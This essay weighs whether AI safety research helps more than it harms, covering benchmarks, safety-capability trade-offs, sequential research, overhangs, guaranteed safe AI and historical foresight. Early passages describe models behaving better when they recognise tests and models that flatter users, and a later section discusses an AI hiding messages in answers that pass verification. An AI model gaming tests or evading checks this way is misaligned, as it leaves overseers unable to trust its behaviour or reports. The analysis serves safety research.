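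How much harm a model does also depends on who uses it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time in conversations about suicide attempts. But they estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed that many more teenagers used ChatGPT. The exposure estimates are rough, and nobody observed the harm itself. Still, a benchmark score doesn't account for how many people use a model, so it can't replace the social model that Critch asks for. If a safety improvement makes a chatbot more popular, the number of failures can rise even though the failure rate falls.

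Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, it will misbehave on 10% of the benchmark. A more capable successor that recognises 90% of them will misbehave on only 2%, even if it behaves no better in real use. The safety score would rise with capability, and a developer could mistake this for progress. The higher score could even pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposed test, if a new training method made the model better at spotting tests without improving its score on ordinary tasks.

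MASK uses prompts written by people and avoids obvious placeholders such as "ABC Company" to reduce this problem. That should help with models that rely on such clues, but a more capable model may find others. Developers could check by comparing test results with a model's behaviour in real use, although they would have to find the failures among millions of ordinary conversations.

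## Is it enough for research to help safety more than capability?

Suppose tests show that a method improves safety ten times as much as it improves capability. A researcher still doesn't know whether to develop it, because a small gain in capability might do more harm than a large gain in safety does good. In 2023, two people argued about how to weigh these effects in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, which records an interview with the head of OpenAI. Their exchange contains three rules for choosing research:

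- avoid any gain in general capabilities;
- seek the highest ratio of safety progress to capability progress;
- maximise S − X × A, where S is the safety progress, A is the acceleration of capabilities, and X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety.

A unit of either kind is what a given amount of labour would discover. The rules disagree when projects differ in size, as these three invented ones do:

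| Project | Safety gain | Capability gain | Ratio | Score if X = 2 | Score if X = 6 | Score if X = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 10 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Large | 100 | 20 | 5 | 60 | −20 | −140 |

Someone who avoids all capability gains will choose the small project, and so will someone who wants the highest ratio of safety to capability. Under the formula, the medium project beats the small one only if 10 − X is greater than 1, so X must be below 9. The large project is best if X is below about 4.7. If X is 12, the medium project does more harm than good even though it helps safety ten times as much as capability. So helping safety more than capability is not enough to make research worthwhile.

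An analogy that one researcher credits to Critch makes the same point. AI development has a capabilities tank and an alignment tank, most research adds something to both, and humanity loses if the capabilities tank fills first. Suppose the alignment tank needs another 900 litres and the capabilities tank only 100. If research adds two litres of alignment for every litre of capability, the capabilities tank will fill first. Preventing that requires at least nine litres of alignment for every litre of capability.

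### Why follow a stricter rule than the formula?

The commenter who wanted to avoid capability gains agreed that the ratio was the underlying goal. But people have strong incentives to build more powerful AI and are good at persuading themselves that their own work is safe, so they thought a strict rule would lead to better decisions. For example, suppose X is 4 and a researcher expects a project to add 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, for a score of 6. If she has overlooked 2 more units of capability, the true score is −2.

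Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, makes a similar case in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It says that because capabilities work brings money and prestige, people will find arguments for it more easily than arguments against it. Any group can also advance capabilities without asking the others, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Conjecture therefore wants the case for advancing capabilities to be overwhelming. In the comments, a critic who had worked in two alignment groups said the incentives there mostly discouraged capabilities work. According to the critic, alignment researchers feel uncomfortable about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and their friends expect them to avoid such work. If the critic is right, some alignment researchers may be rejecting useful projects.

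A strict rule would also set back safety research. One participant in a related debate guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%, partly because researchers would crowd into the topics that remained.

It is also unclear which projects do not increase capability. The commenter who favoured the strict rule counted only general abilities such as reasoning and planning, and thought that most research on resisting attacks would pass, since it can make an image classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. The opponent replied that any research that makes real products more robust or honest also makes them more valuable. Both can be right about the same project, because one is considering general abilities and the other commercial value. The strict rule is practical only if it counts just general abilities,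 which leaves out the investment that a better product attracts.

### How much harm does a capability gain do?

The participant who guessed at the cost of dropping topics also challenged critics of safety research to put numbers on their claims, and offered an estimate based on three of them:

- Safety researchers are between 1% and 10% of all AI researchers.
- If they ignore side effects, each speeds up capabilities 10% as much as they would by working on capabilities directly.
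- Advancing capabilities by a month does 10 times as much harm as advancing safety research by a month does good.

With the higher figure for the number of safety researchers, a month of safety work speeds up capabilities by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 months. That does as much harm as losing 0.1 months of safety progress, so the side effects cancel 10% of the benefit. With the lower figure, they cancel 1%.

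The same labour moves a large field less than a small one, so the estimate also implies that X is the first number times the third, or between 0.1 and 1. This is far below 9, and the large project in the table would easily be the best. The participant's final estimate was that side effects cancel about 1% of the benefit, because AI progress depends on better hardware and experience with products as well as research.

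Most of the disagreement is about the second number. The participant thought that many safety researchers would put it at 100%, and at 1,000% for good alignment work. If each safety researcher speeds up capabilities ten times as much as a capabilities researcher does, the harm is between one and ten times the benefit.

People who believe in a high number argue that those who worry about very powerful AI think harder about how it might work, and so have better ideas for building it. Their main example is RLHF. Others reply that the field already overrates clever ideas, and that most progress has come from spending more money to build bigger models. On this view, safety-minded people sped up AI mainly by training GPT-3 at OpenAI, which was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities rather than a side effect of safety work.

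An essay on dual-use alignment research offers some evidence for a higher number. One safety researcher may matter even though hundreds of thousands of people work in AI. Only about 50 papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2022 dealt with robustness, so a single good paper was about a fiftieth of that subfield. The author thought few of the others were relevant to superintelligence, and guessed that a safety researcher was one of about ten people doing comparable work. This is a reason to doubt that others would soon have done the same work, but it doesn't show that the work speeds up AI very much.

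The third number may change too. Acceleration leaves everyone less time to prepare for AI, including the people who write laws or improve cybersecurity. The participant therefore expected each lost month to do more harm as more of society began preparing.

### The work that more people cannot speed up

In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, objects to treating all safety progress as interchangeable. He thinks most people who justify research by saying it helps alignment more than capabilities are doing more harm than good, because they use up time that extra labour cannot replace.

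He illustrates this with a simple model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are split evenly among four problems that each take 25 years of sequential work. Researchers can work on all four at once, but adding people won't solve any of them faster.

If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve alignment. A project that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so alignment fails even if the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

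In this model no single value of X is right. Bringing AGI forward by one year does no harm, because there was a year to spare, but bringing it forward by a second year means the sequential work won't be finished in time. Real researchers don't know how long that work will take, so for them the expected harm grows more gradually. Suppose they think the work is equally likely to finish at any time in a 20-year period, and that AGI will arrive somewhere in the middle of that period. Each month of acceleration then lowers the chance of finishing in time by 1/240, or about 0.4 percentage points.

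Simply counting person-years can mislead. Suppose a project saves 10 person-years of alignment work but brings AGI one month closer. With 60 alignment researchers, the lost month removes 5 person-years of work, so the project seems to gain 5. With 400 researchers, the lost month removes 33, so the project loses 23. The project becomes harmful once the field grows past 120 people. But work that must be done in sequence loses a month in both cases, and the 5 person-years gained in the smaller field don't restore that month.

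Soares thinks studying the behaviour of existing AI systems is mostly parallel work, because many people can make observations at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly sequential. He compares the search for concepts to Einstein's work on general relativity, which he thinks needed one person to spend years rethinking the subject. Fields also sometimes build on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation replaces those ideas, and a field that needs three such replacements can't complete them in five years.

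He therefore rejects the argument that safety research should wait until systems are more advanced and many more talented people want to help. He expects only a few years between the first primitive AGI and disaster, and more researchers would not lengthen that period.

He still favours more work on the theory of agents and optimisation, even though it might also help people build AGI, because it makes progress on the sequential problems. He also thinks researchers in this area are more likely to keep a dangerous discovery to themselves. But he admits that if unusual research does bring AGI closer, it is more likely to bring it much closer, since others may not be about to make the same discovery.

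### Is alignment research really so sequential?

The participant who asked for numbers replied that Soares had given no real evidence that alignment needs sequential work while capabilities research can proceed in parallel. The model's conclusion depends on its figures. If the longest problem took 10 years instead of 25, losing two years out of 26 would not harm the sequential work, and a project that completed 900 person-years would be excellent.

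Leading alignment researchers tend to start their own programmes instead of joining someone else's, so making the field four times larger doesn't finish the job in a quarter of the time. This gives some support to the sequential view, but the evidence is ambiguous. If nobody knows which approach will work, having four groups try different ones improves the chance that one succeeds, so extra people can still help.

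Others answered that the conceptual work itself depends on better AI. One critic thought that much of it was confused and needed real systems that could plan and pursue goals, because without them researchers would struggle to tell progress from a persuasive mistake. If the sequential work can't begin until such systems exist, it has only the time between their arrival and the arrival of dangerous AI. Research that brings both forward by a year leaves that time unchanged, but the work still loses a year if only dangerous AI arrives a year sooner.

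AI might also do the sequential work. If a system could do 25 years of one person's thinking in two and a half years, the number of years available would matter much less. This would help only if the system became capable and trustworthy enough to do the work before AGI became dangerous. Some researchers want to advance capabilities to make that more likely.

### Speeding up the capabilities that safety needs

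One proposal is to improve the skills that AI systems need for alignment research, such as philosophical reasoning and judging arguments on questions with no known answer. If AI could take over safety research before it gained more dangerous abilities, people would have time in between to use the results. In another version of the proposal, AI with better strategic judgement might realise that building a more powerful successor was too dangerous and help persuade people to stop. The proponent of this version acknowledges that the same judgement would help a misaligned AI seize power.

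For example, suppose a project brings automated safety research forward by 12 months and dangerous AI forward by 4. The gap between them grows by 8 months. But if the new skills are just as useful for building AI, both arrive 12 months sooner. The gap stays the same, and everyone working on laws or looking for better alignment methods loses a year.

A critic of the idea expects something close to the second result, because poor reasoning about messy problems also holds back AI systems that do capabilities research. Past improvements have spread from one kind of task to others. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed a minor trick, improved answers on many kinds of task and led developers to train models specifically for reasoning. Training on logic puzzles has also improved models' results in unrelated mathematics.

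The critic adds that lack of trust, rather than lack of skill, may be what prevents us from handing alignment research to AI. Current models still flatter their users and behave in ways their developers didn't intend, and a brilliant AI researcher that tells people what they want to hear could make alignment research worse. The critic would rather work directly on such faults, for example by making models less likely to notice when someone is testing them.

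Supporters sometimes say that they can't speed up capabilities much because companies have already made all the easy improvements. The critic replies that supporters also consider their project easy and neglected, and that these claims conflict if the project overlaps with capabilities research. This is a good objection to a broad project, but a project might avoid it by showing that its gains stay within a narrow skill. The critic promises to reconsider if someone produces examples.

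Another proposal is to make AI more capable by building better agents rather than training larger models. An agent is a system that uses a model repeatedly to plan and carry out steps. An agent built on a smaller model may be safer than an equally capable larger model because people can read more of its reasoning. One supporter guessed that combining better agents with smaller models would make deception less likely. A sceptic answered that companies would build agents anyway. The proposal also does little good if companies use the better agent designs with their largest models.

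*In favor of accelerating problems you’re trying to solve* defends acceleration with the example of John von Neumann, who did important mathematics for the first nuclear weapons and later helped shape nuclear deterrence policy. His work on the bomb may have given him influence over how governments used it. But the example doesn't show that building the bomb sooner made the world safer. It also relies on counting decades without a nuclear war as a success of deterrence, when luck may be part of the reason.

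### When the same result helps or harms

This section has so far assumed that each project has a fixed effect on safety and capability. The essay with the count of robustness papers argues that a result has no fixed value. It compares research to a game on a tree of technologies, where discovering one technology makes the ones that depend on it easier to reach. In this game, some branches lead to a safe superintelligence and others to a dangerous one, and the most reckless developers will build whichever becomes possible first.

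People working on AI have different aims. Some want to discover as much as possible, some want profitable technologies, and some want superintelligence as soon as possible, whether or not it is safe. Safety researchers succeed if safe superintelligence is built before the unsafe kind.

Suppose a dangerous system and a safe one both need the same robustness method, but the dangerous one also needs a planning method and the safe one also needs a way to check an AI's goals. Publishing the robustness method makes the dangerous system possible if only the planning method already exists, and the safe system possible if only the way to check goals does. A laboratory test of the robustness method would give the same result in both cases.

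The best time to publish can therefore depend on other people's work. If researchers in the first case will learn to check goals in three years, keeping the robustness method private until then prevents the dangerous system from becoming possible before the safe one. This works only if nobody else discovers the method in the meantime.

The essay advises a powerful group to take the shortest route to safe superintelligence that doesn't pass close to a dangerous one. A weaker group should predict what kind of AI the rest of the field will build and do research that would make that kind safer. The author worries less about making existing products 5% better than about giving AI new abilities, so a method's commercial value is a poor guide to its danger.

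Using the model requires predicting which technologies lead where, and people disagree even about what existing computers can do. In the discussion of the essay, one reader suggested that no branch might be dangerous yet, because existing computers might be unable to support an AI that could take over. Another thought they were powerful enough and that only the right algorithm was missing. These readers could therefore disagree about whether the same discovery was harmless or catastrophic.

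### Is faster progress always harmful?

All three rules count a gain in capability against the research, which may be wrong, depending on what the gain changes. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* points out that people who want slower progress may want protective technologies to come first, a dangerous technology to develop more gradually, or more years before it arrives. An advance can help with one of these aims and hurt another.

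In January 2023, Sam Altman said he hoped AGI would begin soon but develop slowly, which he considered safest. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he thought early and gradual releases would give institutions time to adapt. He also described capabilities and alignment as "almost the same thing", because each had helped the other. A critic replied that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. The critic argued that reaching a more dangerous level sooner doesn't protect anyone, since today's weaker systems couldn't kill everyone.

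A better argument for some acceleration is based on overhangs, abilities that developers could get from existing resources but haven't yet. Christiano argued that progress people hold back now may come faster later. One participant in the debate suggested that advancing AI by a year today might bring powerful AI only half a year closer, because hardware and training new researchers would still take time. We would lose a year now but get half a year back later, when AI was more advanced and safety research more useful. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the loss and gain cancel out (−1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0).

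If later years are worth more than that, acceleration helps. But the same participant thought that faster progress had probably become harmful in expectation around the time of GPT-3, and opponents dated the change to GPT-2. A preliminary study of past technologies, which used a small dataset and no rigorous statistics, also found that large advances had no effect on the later rate of progress, which would mean we don't get the half-year back.

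Conjecture argues that closing an overhang is no different from discovering a new capability. For years, only a small circle of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, knew about step-by-step prompting. Once it became public, companies trained their models to use it. Conjecture adds that early gains compound, so a small advance now could bring catastrophe much closer.

A critic pointed out that steady exponential growth doesn't have this effect. If capability doubles every year, an extra 10% brings every later milestone forward by log₂(1.1) years, or about 50 days, whether the gain comes early or late. More generally, if the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability, a gain moves us to a later point on the same curve, so all later milestones come forward by the same amount. Compounding matters if an advance also makes the field grow faster, as ChatGPT may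 have done by attracting investment.

Another commenter imagined a button that would make several years of capabilities research happen at once and then stop all such research for the same number of years. Pressing it would give safety researchers better systems to study without bringing AGI any closer. Closing an overhang is clearly good in this example because a pause follows, but real advances don't come with one.

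Critch's point about accumulating hardware has a similar weakness. With computing power doubling every year, a three-year pause in AI research would leave developers with eight times as much computing power. But AI companies are the reason for much of the investment in chips and power stations. If the pause slowed the doubling to once every two years, developers would have only 2.8 times as much.

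Delaying AI would also delay its benefits. Altman imagined AI discovering more in a year than humanity has in 70,000, which could include cures for most diseases. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would on average save more of the people alive today than would die waiting, as long as it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. There is little reason to want a delay, though, for those who expect companies and governments to waste the extra year.

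Amodei called for slower development to try to put such extra time to use. If companies agreed to advance only as fast as safety knowledge allowed, safety research could make AI more capable without bringing dangerous AI any closer, because they would wait before using the gain. X would then be close to zero. If they kept racing, the sequential work could permanently lose months because of the same research. To decide whether a capability gain is acceptable, a researcher therefore has to judge whether companies will keep such an agreement.

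## Could the benefit be proved before the research is done?

If someone proved that a research direction was harmless in every use, researchers would not have to predict what AI companies will do, such as whether they will keep an agreement to slow down. But the proof would have to show that no harm would follow, whoever got the results, whatever they used them for, and whatever the future circumstances. Examples of harmless uses cannot establish this, however many there are, because a single harmful use would refute it.

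Mathematicians can prove claims about infinitely many cases. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a neural network that had learned to add. His team's software worked out the network's method and wrote it as ordinary computer code. The team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. They could do this because the rules of arithmetic determine what happens in every case, but nobody has comparable rules for what people will do with a discovery.

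Testing gives a weaker kind of assurance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in, and concludes that the car probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing, so being 95% sure would require about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the result holds only while driving conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them.

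Robust benefit is a less sweeping claim, but proving it would require comparing the world with the research to the world without it, and no one can observe both.

### What would a "guaranteed safe" AI guarantee?

Engineers can prove a good deal about a particular machine. Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Stuart Russell, want the makers of powerful AI to provide such proof before they release it, just as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must already show that their products are safe. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

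They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach with these three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification in the world model and produces a proof, or a limit on the chance of failure, that other people can check.

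Each part can be more or less rigorous. A world model may be a simulator that nobody understands, or equations that engineers have derived from physics. The weakest specification is the intuition of some human judges, and the strongest encodes everything that people might want in every context. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that a machine has at most a 1% chance of overheating while it runs.

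### Proving that a small controller is safe

Suppose an AI manages a rainwater tank that holds 100 litres. Every minute it chooses how much water to pump out. The tank also has a simple backup pump, which takes a minute to start and then removes 8 litres a minute.

The world model is that rain adds between 0 and 5 litres a minute and that the pumps work as described. The specification is that the tank never holds more than 100 litres. The verifier is a short program that checks each of the AI's choices in advance. It takes the current level, adds 5 litres for the heaviest possible rain, and subtracts the amount the AI has chosen to pump. If the result is 95 litres or less, the AI may go ahead. Otherwise the program switches the AI off and starts the backup pump, which runs until the level is below 90 litres.

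The proof takes three steps:

1. The tank starts at 95 litres or less. Whenever the program approves a choice, the level is still at most 95 a minute later, however hard it rains.
2. If the program refuses, the level is at most 95 at that moment. It rises by at most 5 litres while the backup pump starts, so it reaches at most 100. It then falls by at least 3 litres a minute, because the pump removes 8 and the rain adds at most 5.
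3. The AI takes over again when the level is below 90, which returns the tank to the first step. The tank therefore never overflows, however long the system runs.

The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so it would hold even if the AI were a huge neural network trying to flood the house. This matters because even a small language model is far too large for existing tools to verify usefully, as the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, largely agrees. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) explains that the guarantees concern what happens in the world model, and describes a design like the tank's, in which engineers only need to show that the backup can still rescue the system a step or two later.

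The proof depends on the rain. If a cloudburst adds 7 litres while the level is 95 and the backup is starting, the tank overflows. The proof contains no mistake, but the world model's number for rainfall is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the specification will hold for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a minute and ε is 1 in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 minutes but only 37% after 1,000 minutes (just under 17 hours). Raising it to 99.9% over 1,000 minutes would require an ε of one in a million.

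They also suggest monitoring the system while it runs and switching to the backup when the world stops matching the model. This helps if there is some room left when the surprise comes. With a limit of 90 litres instead of 95, the same cloudburst would bring the tank to 97 litres.

### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024), the most detailed critic of the approach, accepts that verification works on software but denies that it will work on the physical world any time soon. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers had proved that the landing software was free of certain bugs, but not that the rover would land, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software.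 Removing all of the software risk would cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Living things are much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that to predict exactly what a new virus will do to someone, you would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, and a person has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need measurements of a real body to start from. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes.

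Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. A model that puts a machine's temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be true and useful even if nobody knows the actual temperature. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation, because it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. She says one could show that a virus won't infect anyone by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and finding that no pair lets the virus in. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

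This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation. But Dickson had already pointed out that a DNA sequence can do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it directly into a human cell. Ammann's test would show only that a virus can't enter cells by itself, not that the sequence is safe.

A more cautious model also makes safety harder to prove. Suppose the tank's engineers decide to allow for 10 litres of rain a minute. The backup pump removes only 8, so the tank could fill up even with the pump running, and the proof fails. The engineers can buy a bigger pump, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers have no equivalent fix. A model in which anything might happen is sound, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann, called it "risible" to claim that sound and informative over-approximations are feasible.

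Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions visible. They add that if AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier needs a limit that holds for every plan the attacker could choose. An AI could also understand the world well enough to take it over without its developers sharing that understanding.

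Hatfield-Dodds says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Moving the problem can still help, because the tank's owner can't inspect the AI's intentions but can check an assumption about rainfall with a rain gauge. It is less clear how to check an assumption about the effect of a chatbot's answers on the people who read them.

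### Writing down what "safe" means

Even with a perfect model of the rain, the tank's specification may be bad. The system could always meet it while pumping the water into a neighbour's cellar.

Proving benefit in advance gets harder as the AI's work becomes more open-ended. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person who takes it. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody knows how to read a chatbot's beliefs reliably. Easier substitutes, such as a list of banned topics, tend to fail when a capable system looks for ways around them.

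Ammann does not claim to solve this. She thinks the approach is wrong for chatbots but right for jobs that science already understands well, such as running an electricity grid, where engineers can mark certain states as off limits without defining everything people value. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about well-understood, closed settings when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about the urgent dangers of general AI when asked why it matters. He adds that different people often make the two points.

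The same narrowing happened in an argument about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed that such machines should come with proofs of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that each sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take about a thousand years of progress in biology. Omohundro answered that they had meant a much simpler proof. A board of biologists would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that nobody, including a rogue AI, could make the machine produce anything else. That seems achievable, but it leaves the judgement about what is safe entirely to the board.

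Critics also worry that a clever AI could hide a message in an answer that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or refuse, so each use conveys at most one bit of information. But most valuable tasks, from designing a drug to writing a report, have many acceptable answers. She suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose among them. One reader asked what fraction of economically useful work would be left.

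Anyone relying on a proof must also know that it applies to the system they are using. Dickson points out that someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which system is at the other end. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware to stop anyone from altering it afterwards. Neither exists yet in a form that would convince a rival government that a proof applies to a given system.

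By early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds was calling guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asking for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair, since the paper was less than a year old and the British government's research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, was funding projects to test the idea. Since then, the most progress has been on the verifier. Ammann reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems requiring formal proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In July 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance announced that its Seed-Prover system had solved nearly all of the problems. Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help as much with world models and specifications, where most of the difficulty lies. As of October 2026, no leading developer offers a general-purpose AI with a guarantee of this kind, and developers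 still rely mainly on testing.

### From a safe system to beneficial research

Even if engineers overcome all these problems and prove that an AI system meets a good specification, their proof applies only to that system in its world model. To show that their research helps the world, they would also have to show what other people will do with the method and what those people would have done without it.

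The proof for the tank is the same whether the water goes to a vegetable garden or to a factory that makes nerve gas. Verification ensures that a system does what its specification requires, so it serves whoever writes the specification. A dictator could specify that no car may leave the capital without a permit, and then prove that his traffic system enforces this. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that societies will decide together what level of risk to accept, but the proofs would hold even if they don't. They acknowledge that a technical solution isn't enough unless people put it into practice everywhere.

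A proof could also make developers overconfident. A company that can guarantee its system won't crash the power grid may overlook risks the specification left out.

One could try to prove that the research is beneficial by including society in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing a range of things that each person might do and requiring the system to be safe whichever they choose. This works if the system can cope with everything on the list, as the tank copes with any rain up to 5 litres, but it fails for a research direction. If the list includes using the results to build a weapon, then "harmless in every use" is false in the model and can't be proved. If the list leaves that out, the proof succeeds only because its author assumed that nobody would do it.

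One supporter of formal methods cites Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a proof must exist for any safety property a system has. But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that follow from a given set of axioms. It would guarantee a proof that some research is harmless only if the harmlessness followed from axioms about how people behave, and nobody has such axioms.

### How well have researchers foreseen the uses of their work?

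Without a proof, researchers have to rely on foresight. The best-known failure of foresight was by the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), he wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. He contrasted them with ballistics and aerodynamics, which had obvious military value, and took comfort in thinking his own subject harmless.

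Number theory went about three more decades without a practical use. Then in 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, used it to design a new kind of cipher. The cipher relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy, while recovering them from the result is extremely hard. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently had the same idea in 1977. Armed forces have used such ciphers to protect their communications, and almost everyone who has paid for something online has used them too.

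People usually cite the atomic bomb to refute Hardy's other example, relativity, but the Global Positioning System is a clearer case. The American military built it and uses it to guide bombs. Because of relativity, the clocks on its satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so the system would soon be useless if its engineers hadn't corrected for the difference. In the case of the bomb, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch did use Einstein's formula E = mc², in the winter before the war, to work out how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. By March 1940, months before Hardy's book came out, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had told the British government that a uranium bomb was possible. But Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures on the bomb at Los Alamos, later denied that anyone needed relativity to understand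 fission.

Hardy also claimed in the book that none of his own discoveries had ever been useful. Yet in 1908 he had written a short letter about heredity, and geneticists still use its result, the Hardy–Weinberg law, to estimate how many people carry a disease. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease that requires two copies of a faulty gene, the law implies that about 1 in 50 carries a single copy.

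People remember Hardy's prediction because it failed so badly, but the effects of research can sometimes be foreseen. In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt founded a charity to fight polio, and it funded research to prevent the disease. Jonas Salk developed a vaccine, and a trial involving about 1.8 million children showed in 1955 that it worked. American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952, an epidemic year, to about 5,500 in 1957. The researchers were right about the main effect, but they did not foresee that Cutter Laboratories would sell batches containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed 10.

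The polio researchers had an easier task than Hardy. They were working on one disease, doctors were waiting to use the result, and a trial could measure the benefit before most children received the vaccine. Hardy was trying to predict every future use of an abstract theory, and he took its lack of apparent practical use as evidence that it was safe, when he just couldn't see the uses yet.

Expertise doesn't always help either. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about this in the newspaper and within weeks thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He later assigned his patent on the idea to the British navy to keep it secret. The two men knew much the same physics, and someone who asked both for advice in 1933 would have had good reason to trust Rutherford over Szilard.

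AI research falls somewhere between polio research and number theory in how predictable its benefits are. The inventors of RLHF saw in 2017 that their method might make AI both safer and more capable, and it has done both. They couldn't have known how large either effect would be, and people still argue about the balance between the two.

### When the effects point both ways

Suppose a research project will cut the risk of a catastrophic AI accident by 1 percentage point but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by between 0.2 and 2 points. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the project's overall effect lies between a 0.8-point improvement and a 1-point worsening.

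The researcher could take an average. If every value between 0.2 and 2 is equally likely, the average increase in misuse risk is 1.1 points, so the project does slightly more harm than good. But if she is unsure about the order of magnitude, she might give every doubling within that range the same probability, so that the figure is as likely to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 as between 1 and 2. The average is then about 0.78 points, and the project is beneficial. Both ways of spreading the probability are reasonable, and she has no evidence that favours either.

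Philosophers call this cluelessness, the inability to tell, even roughly, whether an act's total effects are good or bad. James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and therefore who is born, and those people change the lives of others for thousands of years. Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendant is Adolf Hitler. The bandit can see only the life he saves, which is a minute part of the total effect. Lenman concluded that the total can't be what makes an act right or wrong.

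In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argued that many of these cases are less troubling than they seem. The bandit has no more reason to think that mercy will lead to a tyrant than that killing the woman will. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in his expectations, and he can decide based on the woman's life. Greaves thought cases of what she called "complex cluelessness" were much harder. Someone who gives money to prevent malaria has specific reasons to expect this to change the size of the population, and to think the change could be good or bad. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so they can't simply cancel out.

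Safety research is usually like the malaria case. Alignment makes accidents less likely but also gives bad principals a better tool, and these two effects are not symmetrical.

Some philosophers respond by keeping every reasonable set of probabilities instead of choosing one. They call one option better than another only if it is better on every set. By this standard, the project above is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and a small improvement doesn't change that. If the researcher finds a way to cut accident risk by a further 0.1 points, the range becomes 0.9 points better to 0.9 points worse, so she still can't say whether the project is beneficial. Evidence about misuse would help more. If she learned that the project couldn't raise misuse risk by more than 0.9 points, it would be beneficial on every set of probabilities.

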